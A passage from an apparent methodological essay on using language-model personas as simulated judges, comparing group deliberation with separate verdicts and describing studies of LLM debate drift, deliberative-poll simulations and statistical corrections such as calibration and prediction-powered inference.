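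Deliberation could have improved awards by raising them, since there is no correct award to compare them with. Jurors who hear the case for severity may understand the harm better. But deliberation also made dollar awards more erratic, which counts against it whatever the right award is, because when two juries hear the same case and return very different sums, at least one of them is badly wrong. In *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, a review of a book that reports this and related experiments, Feigenson notes that jurors begin with shared intuitions about how reprehensible the conduct was. Much of the trouble may therefore lie in turning that judgment into dollars.

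If Ruth's committee is meant to reproduce what the population thinks now, discussion may move the judges away from that target, because the public has not had the same discussion. The designer could detect this with a survey. If the target is what people would think after reflection, there is no known correct answer to compare against, so the designer has to judge a shift in the judges' views by how it came about.

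Better information is the easiest standard to apply. The designer can give the facts from the discussion to other judges who don't talk to one another. If their judgments shift as far as the group's did, the facts are enough to explain the group's shift.

Theorists of deliberative democracy also ask whether other people could accept the reasons behind a decision, including the people it disadvantages. Other people could accept "Ruth was miserable that winter" as a reason, but not "everyone else here has agreed." But an argument can persuade outsiders for the same bad reason it persuaded the group, as the asymmetry among jurors suggests.

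Another standard is whether a judgment is stable on reflection. The designer asks each judge again later, alone, after the judge has heard the best case for the other side. A view that someone adopted only to end an argument may not survive this, but a settled prejudice probably will. All of these standards are more useful for detecting a bad shift than for confirming a good one.

### When the information is worth the lost independence

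Suppose ten judges rate Ruth's month. On average, each rates it 2 points too high because none of them has considered how few free evenings the plan leaves her. Each judge also makes independent errors with a variance of 4. If they rate the month separately, the mean squared error of their average is 2² + 4/10 = 4.4.

Now the judges discuss the plan, and somebody counts the evenings, which lowers the shared error to 1 point. But two talkative judges dominate, and everyone else adopts the average of those two judges' views. Only two people's idiosyncratic errors now cancel, so the mean squared error is 1² + 4/2 = 3, which is still lower than with separate votes. If counting the evenings had lowered the shared error only to 1.8 points, the mean squared error would have been 1.8² + 4/2 = 5.24, and separate votes would have been better. The discussion improves on separate votes only if it lowers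 the shared error from 2 points to below about 1.55, a reduction of nearly a quarter.

Dividing a larger committee into isolated groups makes discussion much easier to justify. Suppose 50 judges are split into five groups of ten, and two people dominate each group. If the groups' idiosyncratic errors are independent, averaging the groups' judgments cancels errors across ten dominant judges, rather than across the two who would dominate a single discussion.

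| Arrangement | Shared error falls to 1 | Shared error falls to 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 judges, separate votes | 4.40 | 4.40 |
| 10 judges, one discussion | 3.00 | 5.24 |
| 50 judges, separate votes | 4.08 | 4.08 |
| 50 judges, five isolated discussions | 1.40 | 3.64 |

The separate votes are the same in both columns because those judges never learn about the evenings. With five groups, even the small reduction in shared error is worth having.

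### A design that keeps both

These results suggest a procedure with four steps:

1. Every judge gives a private verdict before any discussion.
2. The judges discuss the outcome in several small groups, with no contact between groups.
3. Every judge gives a second private verdict and is free to disagree with the group.
4. The designer averages the second verdicts within each group, then averages the groups.

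The first verdicts show how far discussion moved people, and in which direction. Keeping the groups small and separate limits how far one dominant speaker's mistakes can spread. One minute was enough for groups of five to discuss the questions in Buenos Aires, but judging a month of someone's life presumably takes longer. The second private verdict lets a judge use what the group said without having to endorse its compromise. The designer should also have the judges rate a few outcomes twice without discussing them, to measure how much of the change comes merely from rating again.

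The spread between the groups' averages is a better guide to uncertainty than the spread within any one group, whose members may agree because they have just spent an hour together. If five groups rate Ruth's month at 3, 4, 4, 5 and 8, the result depends heavily on who talked to whom, and the designer should have little confidence in the average of 4.8. If all five start near 6 and finish near 8, their agreement is harder to interpret. They may all have noticed the same fact about Ruth, or it may be easier to argue for parties than for quiet evenings, just as the jurors found it easier to argue for higher awards. Averaging across groups would preserve the shift in either case. To tell which had happened, the designer would have to look at the groups' reasons and, where possible, ask Ruth.

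## Tests of simulated deliberation

A designer can put simulated judges through the same procedure as a real group in a few minutes, and repeat it as often as the budget allows. The result predicts what people would decide only if the judges change their verdicts for roughly the reasons that people do. Most experiments on this question follow one routine:

1. A program asks each judge for a private verdict, which none of the others sees.
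2. The judges take turns to speak. The speaker's prompt contains its persona, the question and everything anyone has said so far, and the program adds the reply to this shared transcript.
3. When everyone has spoken, the program privately asks each judge for a verdict again. The prompt now includes the transcript, but usually not the judge's earlier verdict.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

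Suppose the judge that models Ruth's sister rates the month of parties 3 before the discussion and 6 after it. The second rating is the model's answer to a longer prompt, so the change may not be due to persuasion. The rating may differ because of what the other judges said, because of what the sister's judge itself said, because any long text before the question shifts the rating, or because the model often gives a different answer the second time. Researchers can't separate these causes by reading the transcript, so they have to remove them one at a time.

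### Drift towards the model's default

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) ran early debates of this kind, mostly on GPT-3.5, in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*. The model wrote life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, who then debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. The debaters privately rated the seriousness of each problem from 0 to 10, and the researchers averaged the ratings across 40 debates per topic. A third debater had only the instruction "You are an American", so its ratings showed the model's answers without a political identity.

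The third debater hardly moved, while the partisans moved towards its views, even when the researchers left it out of the debate. On three of the four topics its ratings leaned towards the Democrats', so the Republicans moved further. Republicans who debated only with other Republicans also became more moderate, whereas a comparable study of real partisans in England found that talking to their own side made them more polarised.

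The strongest evidence comes from changing the model while keeping the personas the same. Taubenfeld and colleagues trained a small open model on 2,000 answers it had written as a Republican, then reran the debates with the personas' life stories unchanged. The default debater's final rating on racism fell from 8.4 to as low as 0.4, depending on the training method, and the partisans' ratings shifted in the same direction. The judges therefore all share an error that comes from the model, and discussion increases its weight in each verdict.

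*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports a related effect in some model families, where the judges' opinions leave the range they started in and move towards a point that none of them held. Judges who only averaged one another's views would stay within that range. If they started with ratings of 2, 4 and 5, for example, they could never all reach 7.

### What the Korean personas thought before they talked

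Taubenfeld and colleagues used models that are now old. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* tested six models available in autumn 2026 and checked the personas' opinions before any discussion. The 640 personas came from a dataset based on Korean census data, with four for each combination of sex, age group, education and region. Each had a profile and a short life story. The personas chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions from two national surveys, of 3,008 and 2,800 people.

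Averaged across questions, the share of GPT-6-sol's personas choosing a position differed from the public's by 31 percentage points. The gap for the other five models was between 23 and 31 points. Nearly all of GPT-6-sol's personas preferred flexible working for parents to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of the public. Adding a full profile and life story did not narrow the gap more than four demographic facts did. It was 41 points with no persona, 30 with the four facts, and 31 with the full profile and story.

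The personas also failed to reproduce differences between groups. In 110 comparisons between two demographic groups, such as older and younger people, GPT-6-sol's personas did about as well as chance. They got the direction of the difference right in 49 comparisons and wrong in 51, with 10 ties.

Differences within a group mostly disappeared. For this test, the personas answered three of the questions in their original form, choosing two options from a list of eight or nine. Two GPT-6-sol personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people matched on those traits. A discussion among such personas starts with much less disagreement than one among real people, unless the designer deliberately includes dissenters.

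### Discussion when nobody can hear it

The Korean researchers selected personas that disagreed and put them in rooms of six, three on each side, for three rounds of discussion. Between 35 and 50% of the personas changed sides, and the even split became a clear majority on six of the seven questions tested. On the eighth question, too few personas disagreed to fill a balanced room. The transcripts looked like good discussions. In grades from two models made by other companies, the share of remarks that responded to someone's earlier point rose from 70% in the first round to 94% in the last.

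The researchers then ran the same judges in what they call a sealed monologue, where each judge again spoke three times but saw only its own earlier remarks. The table shows the percentage of judges choosing one of the two positions, with GPT-6-sol as the model. Every room started at 50%.

| Position | Public | Personas' own answers | After discussion | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
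| Environment before growth | 68 | 90 | 95 | 95 |
| Penalties before voluntary action | 54 | 43 | 42 | 33 |
| Flood and heat protection before clean energy | 70 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Renewables before recycling technology | 51 | 12 | 25 | 24 |
| More childcare before better schooling | 58 | 79 | 93 | 97 |
| Tax relief for families, not cash | 56 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Easier home loans before reserved housing | 53 | 98 | 95 | 93 |

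The two right-hand columns, discussion and monologue, are nearly the same, although the judges in the monologues did not hear one another. In five of the six models, the average difference between the two was less than half a judge per room, even after allowing for sampling error. The difference was somewhat larger for the sixth, Qwen-3.8-flash.

On family support, the judges began evenly split, close to how the Korean public divides, and ended with almost nobody in favour of tax relief. The committees roughly represented the public before the discussion but not after it. In some rooms, judges changed their minds even though they had all started in agreement. When the researchers ran GPT-6-luna on the childcare question with all six judges initially opposed to the position, all six ended in favour.

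Random variation explains only part of the movement. When the researchers asked GPT-6-sol's judges the same question again without letting them speak, 16% of the answers changed, but the rooms stayed close to an even split. So the judges' own speeches seem to matter. A likely reason is that the speaking prompt doesn't include the judge's private answer, which a person would remember. The judge's opening speech can then take whichever side the model tends to argue for, and its later verdicts follow that speech. On several questions, all three judges on the unpopular side switched, so exactly half of the judges changed side.

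The mechanism remains uncertain, but two further results fit this reading. When the opening prompt included one line telling each judge which side it supported, the share of GPT-6-sol's judges that moved fell from about half to almost none. In the other five models, it fell from 40–50% to between 1 and 27%. In a smaller experiment, GPT-6-sol's judges opened by arguing for a side the researchers had assigned, and none later abandoned it. When the researchers hid a judge's own remarks from the prompt asking for its verdict, 47% changed side. Hiding an ally's remarks had no effect.

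Builders must therefore choose whether to remind simulated judges of their positions. The judges drift to the model's usual answer without a reminder and hardly move with one, whereas people remember their positions and still sometimes change them.

The other speakers did have some influence. In individual rooms, the results of discussion and monologue differed by about a third of a judge more than the results of two runs of the same monologue. These differences went in both directions, so they mostly cancel out in the averages. They were largest on the question about penalties, where GPT-6-sol's personas were the most evenly divided. Simulated judges may influence one another mainly where the model has no strong default.

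These results also undermine the safeguard of comparing several isolated groups. The Korean researchers ran 20 balanced groups for each question, and nearly all the groups discussing family support ended unanimous. Because every group ran on the same model, their agreement is not independent evidence that the conclusion is right.

### A real panel on two nuclear reactors

In 2017 a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day discussion session. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* recreated the process with 498 simulated judges, each built from a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The judges read short summaries of both sides' arguments and then held three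 rounds of discussion in groups of six. The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming among those who chose a side.

| | At first | After information | After discussion | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
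| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

The real panel recommended resuming construction, while all six models ended with a majority for halting it. Information moved the panel slightly towards resuming, but moved five of the six models the other way. Discussion again ended within 9 points of the sealed monologue. All six models gave the panel's actual recommendation when the researchers asked for it directly, so the mismatch wasn't due to ignorance of the outcome. Giving the plant an invented name didn't bring any model more than 2 points closer to the panel.

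The panel's nearly constant percentages are a little misleading because they leave out the undecided, who fell from 35.8% of the panel at the start to 3.3% at the end. As many people made up their minds, support for resuming rose from about 37% to about 57% of the whole panel. When GPT-6-sol's judges could reserve judgment, only 11% did so at the start, which left far fewer of them with a decision to make.

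The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in some ways. The real session lasted three days and included experts, moderators and time for questions, while the simulated judges exchanged remarks of two to four sentences. Their personas contained only five facts each, and the researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Judges built from long interviews might do better, though nobody appears to have tried this with a real deliberative poll.

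A further experiment avoids most of these objections. The researchers showed each judge an argument against its current position and varied only the label giving the argument's source. With GPT-6-sol, 93% of the judges switched sides when the argument was labelled as their own last remark, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. In all six models, judges switched less often when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no label. The researchers didn't run the test on people, who may also discount what strangers tell them. But a group whose members give so little weight to one another's arguments, and so much to anything they seem to have said themselves, will gain little from discussion.

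### Changes after a balanced briefing

The other comparison with a real deliberative poll uses America in One Room, which brought together 526 registered American voters in 2019. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, built a persona for each voter from 13 facts such as party, age, income and housing. They asked the personas the poll's questions, gave them balanced briefings on its policy topics, and asked again. Their main test includes no discussion, so it measures whether simulated judges respond to information as people do.

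The analysis focused on five statements about political opponents, such as "They are not thinking clearly", which participants rated from 0 to 10. A drop in the ratings is meant to show less hostility.

| | Average change |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile, while people became less hostile. Three other models' personas also became less hostile, but the change was five to seven times as large as in people. DeepSeek's personas hardly changed.

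These averages combine hostile statements with one favourable one, that opponents have good reasons for their views. People's agreement with that statement rose by 1.01 points after the event, but the human average of −0.21 counts this as a rise in hostility. Reversing the item changes the human average to about −0.62 and Gemini's to −1.31, so Gemini moved about twice as far as people did, rather than six and a half times as far. GPT-5.1's average becomes +0.53, which is still in the wrong direction. Wali and Tayyab don't report the separate items for Claude and Llama, so the size of those models' exaggeration remains uncertain.

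A control experiment adds to the doubt about the sizes of these changes. When the researchers replaced the briefings with encyclopaedia articles on pasta, gardening and chess, the ratings from both GPT-5.1 and Gemini fell by 0.75, although these articles give a Republican no reason to think better of Democrats. Some of the change after a political briefing may therefore come from having a long text in the prompt. If that effect is the same for any text, the political content moved GPT-5.1's ratings by +1.25 and Gemini's by only −0.61, which makes GPT-5.1's error look worse and Gemini's much smaller.

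Small changes in wording also affected the results. The original questions referred to opponents as "those people". When the researchers named the opposing party instead, Gemini's change shrank from −1.36 to −0.34.

The real participants had moderated small groups and sessions with competing experts as well as the briefings, so their treatment differed from the models'. Wali and Tayyab tried to narrow the gap by adding remarks from other personas to the prompt. GPT-5.1's average change fell from +0.50 to +0.17, which is nearer to the human figure, but Gemini's exaggeration grew from 6.5 to 18 times the human change, by their original measure. The added remarks pushed both models towards less hostility, which helped GPT-5.1 because it had erred in the hostile direction, and harmed Gemini. A builder can't know whether such remarks will help or harm without a human comparison on the same subject.

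### Representatives trained on real deliberations

The most favourable result comes from models that had learned from real participants and were given a narrower task. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) used records of 1,662 small-group exchanges in the United Kingdom. In each, three to five people wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model acting as mediator drafted a statement the group might accept, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it.

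The researchers trained models to write a participant's criticism of a draft, given the question, the draft and the participant's written opinion. They tested the models on people and questions absent from the training data. In one example, a real participant accepted a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model's criticism included the same concern, while a smaller model's criticism only expressed agreement with the draft.

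Jarrett and colleagues argue that a representative is good enough if the group ends up with a statement that its members would value just as much, even if the representative doesn't use the person's words. The predicted approval of the revised statement fell little or not at all when trained models wrote one or all of the criticisms in a group, but it fell significantly when untrained models did.

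A model predicted the approval figures, and nobody asked the participants whether they liked the new statements. The mediator also tended to ignore unusual criticisms, so one bad representative could do little damage. More importantly, participants never saw one another's opinions or criticisms. A representative had to apply a person's written view to a new draft, but it did not have to predict whether someone else's argument would change that person's mind. This explains how the result can be so much better than the Korean one.

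Such a representative could still be useful to Ruth. Her sister could write once about what makes a good month for her, and the trained model could comment on dozens of draft plans. The sister would then read a few of the comments to check that they match what she would have written. Jarrett and colleagues intend their representatives for use in testing procedures, and don't advocate replacing people with them in real decisions.

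### Debates as a source of reasons

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* proposes using simulated debates to find arguments rather than reach verdicts. In its GPT-6-sol debates, the average judge gave 2.3 distinct reasons in its opening speech and 4.1 by the end of the debate, and 76% of the judges gave reasons for both sides.

An argument can be useful even if the simulated judge that produced it doesn't represent any real person. If a simulated sister objects that the plan leaves Ruth only two free evenings, anyone can count the evenings, and Ruth can say whether she minds. The number of simulated judges who accept the argument is much weaker evidence, because their verdicts depend heavily on the model and on their own earlier remarks.

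It is not yet clear how well debates do this. The Korean surveys recorded opinions but not reasons, so the researchers couldn't check whether Koreans would raise the same arguments. A consideration that matters to real people but rarely appears in the training data may be missing from every debate. Measures of quality are also inconclusive. The sealed monologues scored at least as well as the debates on how fully speakers justified their views, and when two of the researchers scored a sample of remarks on this measure themselves, they agreed only slightly.

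A better test would collect the reasons people give in a real discussion and count how many also appear in the simulated debate. It should compare the debate with a simpler method, such as asking the model directly for the best arguments on each side, because the debate is worth the extra computation only if it produces more of those reasons. The participants could also read the arguments that appeared only in the simulation and mark the ones they wish they had considered.

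Readers of the debate also need to see which argument moved which judge. *Belief Engine* (2026) proposes a simulator that extracts the arguments from each remark and updates a judge's position by an explicit rule, so readers can trace every change. It cites another comparison, DelibSim, in which groups of language models matched people in the quality of their discussion but not in how their conclusions developed. An explicit rule would make such a failure easier to locate, but the designer would still have to fit the rule to real people.

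### Choosing between discussion and separate verdicts

Researchers have compared discussion with voting mostly on questions that have a correct answer. *Debate or Vote* (2025) proves that, in a simple model where judges update on one another's answers, the expected change in each judge's confidence in the correct answer is zero from one round to the next. Nearly all the improvement over a single judge then comes from the majority vote, which doesn't require discussion. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a rival theory in which discussion can beat the initial vote under certain conditions. Experiments give some support to both theories. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), debate gained little over voting with one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, but kept a clear advantage with another, Qwen3-4B.

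On questions about values, discussion has not consistently brought simulated judges closer to what the modelled people would say. Separate verdicts are therefore the better default for estimating what people think. They preserve any disagreement among the judges, and the designer can measure their errors and calculate how many independent judges they are equivalent to. They also take less computation per judge. Six judges who speak for three rounds and vote twice produce 30 replies, many of which require reading a long transcript. The same number of replies would provide separate verdicts from 30 judges, spread over several models.

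Discussion is better suited to finding considerations that no judge would mention alone. The designer can take the best of these to Ruth, or give them to fresh judges who vote separately.

Before using the verdicts from a discussion, a builder should find out what makes them change. The table shows how this might look, with invented numbers for six judges who rate Ruth's month.

| Condition | What it adds | Average rating |
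|---|---|---|
| Private verdict | | 5.0 |
| Same question again | Random variation | 5.1 |
| After an irrelevant text | A longer prompt | 5.4 |
| After a sealed monologue | The judge's own speeches | 7.2 |
| After discussion | The other judges | 7.4 |
| The six real people after discussion | | 4.2 |

The discussion seems to have raised the rating by 2.4 points, but only 0.2 points of that increase depend on the judges hearing one another. The builder should also compare the rooms one by one, in case the judges influence each other in opposite directions in different rooms. Starting some rooms with everyone on the same side would show whether the outcome depends on the judges' opinions at all. Reminding the judges of their private verdicts would show how much of the change comes from forgetting.

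The last row is the most expensive to fill, and the others can't replace it. Even if the simulated judges really did persuade one another, it might be of things that people wouldn't accept. In this example, the real group's rating fell while the simulated group's rose. The builder should discard the rating of 7.4 and keep the separate verdict of 5.0, which is closer to what the people concluded, though still too high.

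## Correcting shared errors with real people's verdicts

Only the six real people's answer showed that the simulated judges had rated Ruth's month too high. The ratings alone look the same whether the judges are all correct or share an error.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove a version of this for language models that compare two answers at a time. In their model, the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another depends on how far apart the two are in apparent quality:

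apparent quality = θ + c × x

Here θ is the answer's real quality, x is 1 for a wordy answer and 0 for a terse one, and c is the judge's bias towards wordiness. If we add a number to θ for every wordy answer and subtract it from c, every answer's apparent quality stays the same, so the probability of each verdict doesn't change. More comparisons don't help us estimate c. In 48 sets of verdicts from real models, every value of c fitted the data equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

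For Ruth's committee, let x mark the plans that contain parties. Statistical software will still return an estimate of the judges' bias towards parties, but only under the assumption that plans with parties are no better or worse than other plans. For someone who loves parties, correcting for that estimate would introduce an error.

Biases about presentation are easier to find. The designer can show the judges a terse and a wordy version of the same content, and any difference between the verdicts must be bias. GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate of two equally good answers every time. This kind of test can't isolate a bias about the parties to a plan, because removing the parties changes the plan.

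Judges can also correct some biases that a person has named for them. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tested seven kinds of bias, such as being swayed by formatting. Asking a judge to criticise its own first verdict for the named bias gave the highest accuracy in most combinations of model and bias. However, someone has to discover that the judges overrate parties before a designer can tell them so.

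### Subtracting a measured bias

The simplest correction is calibration. Suppose 20 of the modelled people have lived through a month of parties. They rate it 4.6 on average, while their simulated judges rate it 7.1. The designer subtracts the difference, 2.5, from each of the remaining judges' ratings of that month.

This can correct the average without correcting any individual rating. If two other people would rate the month 3 and 6, and their judges return 8 and 6, the calibrated ratings are 5.5 and 3.5. Their average is correct, but each rating is off by 2.5 points, and the happier person appears less happy.

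Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found a similar pattern in a larger test. Digital twins running on four language models answered the same 44-item personality questionnaire as the people they modelled. The researchers estimated each question's bias from 10, 25 or 50% of the participants, then used those estimates to correct the other participants' twins. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits for each percentage.

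Correcting each question separately removed most of the difference between twins' and people's average personality scores. It hardly changed how well the twins predicted who would give a higher answer to a question, because subtracting the same number from everyone's answer leaves their order unchanged. Letting the correction also depend on the twin's own answer captured more accurately how each person's answers varied from question to question, and reduced the errors in personality scores. Corrected scores also more closely reproduced how people's traits relate to other psychological measures, most reliably with 25 or 50% of participants. Adding demographic facts made little consistent difference. Forcing the twins' answers to have the same overall distribution as people's worsened the match on individual questions.

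All these corrections relied on real people's answers to the same questions. Knowing that the judges overrate parties by 2.5 points doesn't show how far they underrate the project. A single correction for all plans would probably achieve little, as it would have in Li and colleagues' panels.

For yes-or-no verdicts, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates two error rates from a small set of real people's answers. Suppose a committee approves 90% of the plans that people like and 40% of those they dislike. If it approves 70% of a new batch, the share s that people would like satisfies 0.9s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.7, so s is 60%. This calculation doesn't show which approved plans people would dislike.

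### Combining many simulated verdicts with a few real ones

Calibration gives the simulated verdicts full weight once their bias has been subtracted. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, provides valid margins of error without assuming anything about how good the predictions are. A later version, *PPI++* (2023), also adjusts the weight, w:

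estimate = w × (average simulated verdict) + average of (real verdict − w × simulated verdict)

The first average is over people who have only a simulated judge, and the second is over people who have both a simulated judge and a real verdict. When w = 0, the simulations drop out of the formula, and when w = 1, it is ordinary calibration.

Suppose a designer wants to know how a population would rate the month of parties, and has simulated verdicts for 1,000 people, which average 7.5. Another 50 people, drawn at random from the same population, live through the month and rate it 5.4 on average, while the simulated judges for those 50 people average 7.2. With w = 1, the estimate is 7.5 + (5.4 − 7.2) = 5.7. The simulated verdicts alone would have given 7.5 with a sampling error of about 0.05, which is too small to suggest that anything was wrong.

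How much the simulations add depends on ρ, the correlation between people's verdicts and those of the judges simulating them. This differs from r, the correlation between two judges' errors. The results below assume a standard deviation of 2 for people's ratings and 1.5 for the judges' ratings.

| Method | Standard error | Equivalent number of real verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real verdicts only | 0.28 | 50 |
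| ρ = 0.5, w = 1 | 0.26 | 59 |
| ρ = 0.5, best weight (0.63) | 0.25 | 66 |
| ρ = 0.2, w = 1 | 0.32 | 39 |
| ρ = 0.2, best weight (0.25) | 0.28 | 52 |

When the judges predict individuals badly, giving them full weight has the same effect as discarding 11 of the 50 real verdicts. The best weight avoids this loss but adds the equivalent of only two real verdicts. Increasing the simulated verdicts from 1,000 to a million would raise the best result in the table from 66 to 67.

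*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is right on average for any weight fixed in advance, even if the predictions are biased. But the method only estimates an average, so if the designer applied it to a random sample of Ruth's evenings, it would estimate how much she enjoys such evenings in general. The committee's prediction for next Friday could still be wrong.

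### How many real verdicts the simulations can save

Even with unlimited simulated verdicts added, each real verdict is worth at most as much as 1/(1 − ρ²) real verdicts alone, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real verdicts. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* applies this limit to a study that recruited only 90% of the people it needed. Simulated people, or "twins", could make up the shortfall only if their correlation with real people was at least 0.316, after allowing for differences between the experimental conditions. The highest correlation in the paper's 12 experimental comparisons was 0.260. In 500 random trials of each comparison at the original studies' sizes, no number of twins could make up the missing 10%.

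Simulated twins can roughly reproduce a group's average response without predicting how individuals will differ. In an experiment on how wording affects choices, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations among people and 0.94 among their twins. But the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was only 0.003, so the twins gave almost no information about which people would answer above or below average.

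A second test concerned how far Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's hostility. It suited the twins better because party membership bore directly on the questions. GPT-4.1-mini's estimates of these gaps were off by an average of 46.6 points, on a scale based on 0–100 ratings. A correction learned from 25 people reduced this error to 15.0, and one learned from 500 people reduced it to 3.5. Llama 4 Scout's error stayed near 30 however many people the correction used. The twins modelled different people from those who supplied the real answers, so these figures measure agreement with a similar group rather than accuracy for the people modelled.

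The correction removed bias but did not reliably reduce the number of real verdicts needed. With 115 people, giving GPT-5.4's predictions full weight reduced the variance of the estimate by 4.3% compared with using real answers alone. Estimating the best weight from the same 115 people increased the variance by 7.6%. A small sample may be enough to measure a large bias but still leave the best weight very uncertain, especially when the correction must apply to a different group.

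Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove a stricter limit for yes-or-no verdicts. They wrote about language models that grade other models, but the proof applies to any substitute judge. It assumes that the real verdicts are a random sample, that the correction method is right on average, and that the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the system under evaluation succeeds. Under these conditions ρ² cannot exceed one half, so no correction method can cut the number of real verdicts needed by more than half.

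Suppose Ruth likes 80% of the plans that a system proposes. A rule that approves every plan would agree with her 80% of the time, so the limit applies to any committee that agrees with her no more often than that. If the committee is right about 75% of the plans she likes and 75% of those she dislikes, ρ² is about 0.18, and 50 real verdicts combined with the committee's are about as informative as 61 real verdicts alone.

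A committee can agree with someone on most plans and still be useless as a judge. If Ruth likes 95% of plans and a committee rejects a random 5%, the two agree on 90.5% of plans. The committee also has no bias on average, yet its verdicts contain no information about which plans she dislikes.

Better judges can raise this limit. If the committee makes ε times as many mistakes as the planner, with ε no greater than 1, the limit is 2/ε. For example, if Ruth likes 80% of plans and the committee agrees with her on 90%, it makes half as many mistakes as the planner, so real verdicts could be worth up to four times as much. In the main tests by Dorner and colleagues, on exam questions and chatbot comparisons, the possible gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. They also prove that prediction-powered inference with the best weight is already as precise as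 any unbiased method can be in this setting, so a designer who wants a larger gain needs better judges.

### Running the judges on different models

Mixing models would reduce only the part of a judge's error variance that came from the underlying model, which was 0.3 in the earlier breakdown. If the errors of different models correlate at 0.65, averaging three models reduces that part to 0.23, and averaging more can't reduce it below about 0.2. Constant biases cancel only if some models overestimate and others underestimate.

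Zhang and Ma's comparison of six models included a choice about a vaccine that itself carries some risk. About 45% of people typically refuse it, but in the five models with reported figures, only 0.2 to 9.4% of twins did. Because all five underestimated refusal, averaging them gives 3.3%, which is further from the human figure than the best model's result. Asking ten real people would probably have exposed the error, since four or five of them would typically refuse.

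The models differed more on other tasks. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 effects found in people, while the other five models reproduced between five and seven. Xu and colleagues found a strong preference for wordy answers in several cheap models but not in the leading ones. In such cases, testing the models against real verdicts and using the best one may work better than averaging them all.

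New training data can change the errors that simulated judges share. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes work by Kolluri and co-authors, who trained two small models on about 2.9 million responses from over 400,000 participants in social science experiments. The models' prediction errors on unseen experiments were 30% and 26% lower than GPT-4o's. This is the best sign that real verdicts on some questions can reduce errors on others, though any bias common to all those experiments could remain.

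### Outcomes that nobody has judged

Shared errors are hardest to correct when the outcome is of a new kind, or when people would reach their verdict only after long reflection. Suppose the system proposes that Ruth spend a year living with an AI companion, which nobody has yet done. There are no real verdicts to compare with the simulated ones, so prediction-powered inference cannot estimate the bias.

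| Repair | New kind of outcome | Verdict after long reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration on the same outcome | Only after people try it | No |
| Prediction-powered inference | Only after people try it | No |
| Correction borrowed from similar cases | Yes, if the error is similar | Yes, but hard to check |
| Different models or more training data | Partly | Partly |
| Comparing different wordings | For biases of presentation | For biases of presentation |

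A designer can test a borrowed correction on a kind of outcome that wasn't used to estimate it. For example, the designer could estimate the judges' bias on parties, holidays and hobbies, then check whether the correction works for new jobs. If it passed several such tests, that would be a reason to try it on the companion, but the companion may differ from all the tested outcomes in ways that matter.

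Some evidence suggests that models adjust too little to new circumstances. Zhang and Ma asked twins to predict survey answers from August 2020, and varied the date and the description of the pandemic in the prompt. For three of four models, accuracy changed by half a percentage point or less, even when an invented pandemic replaced COVID-19. This may be because the other information about each person was enough to answer the questions. But if judges treat a new situation as a familiar one, a correction learned from familiar situations will not reveal the mistake.

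The designer can observe the first part of people's reflection. Real people could rate the companion plan at once, after a day with the evidence, and again after a month of discussion and a short trial. If the committee's predictions of these verdicts are all 2 points too high, subtracting 2 from its prediction of a more reflective verdict is a reasonable guess. If its errors are +2, +1 and −1, no fixed correction is safe. In either case, nobody can check the final extrapolation, so Bridgers's reply that people must verify an AI's predictions of their judgments has no complete answer here. The designer can use the committee to find considerations and small trials to run, but should give its number little weight in an irreversible decision.

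### Spending a fixed number of real verdicts

Suppose a designer can collect 240 verdicts from real people. Social plans make up 80% of the committee's decisions and work plans make up 20%. The designer wants the most accurate estimate of how people would rate such plans on average, and to know whether the corrections will also work for new kinds of plan.

1. Reserve 40 verdicts for a kind of plan that plays no part in building or correcting the judges. If the correction makes the verdicts on these plans worse, don't use it on anything new.
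2. Collect 30 verdicts on randomly chosen social plans and 30 on work plans, and have the judges rate the same plans. Calculate the bias and ρ for each kind, as well as the standard deviation of the gap between real and simulated verdicts.
3. Where ρ is below about 0.3, use the average of the real verdicts alone. Even unlimited simulations would add less than the equivalent of one real verdict in ten.
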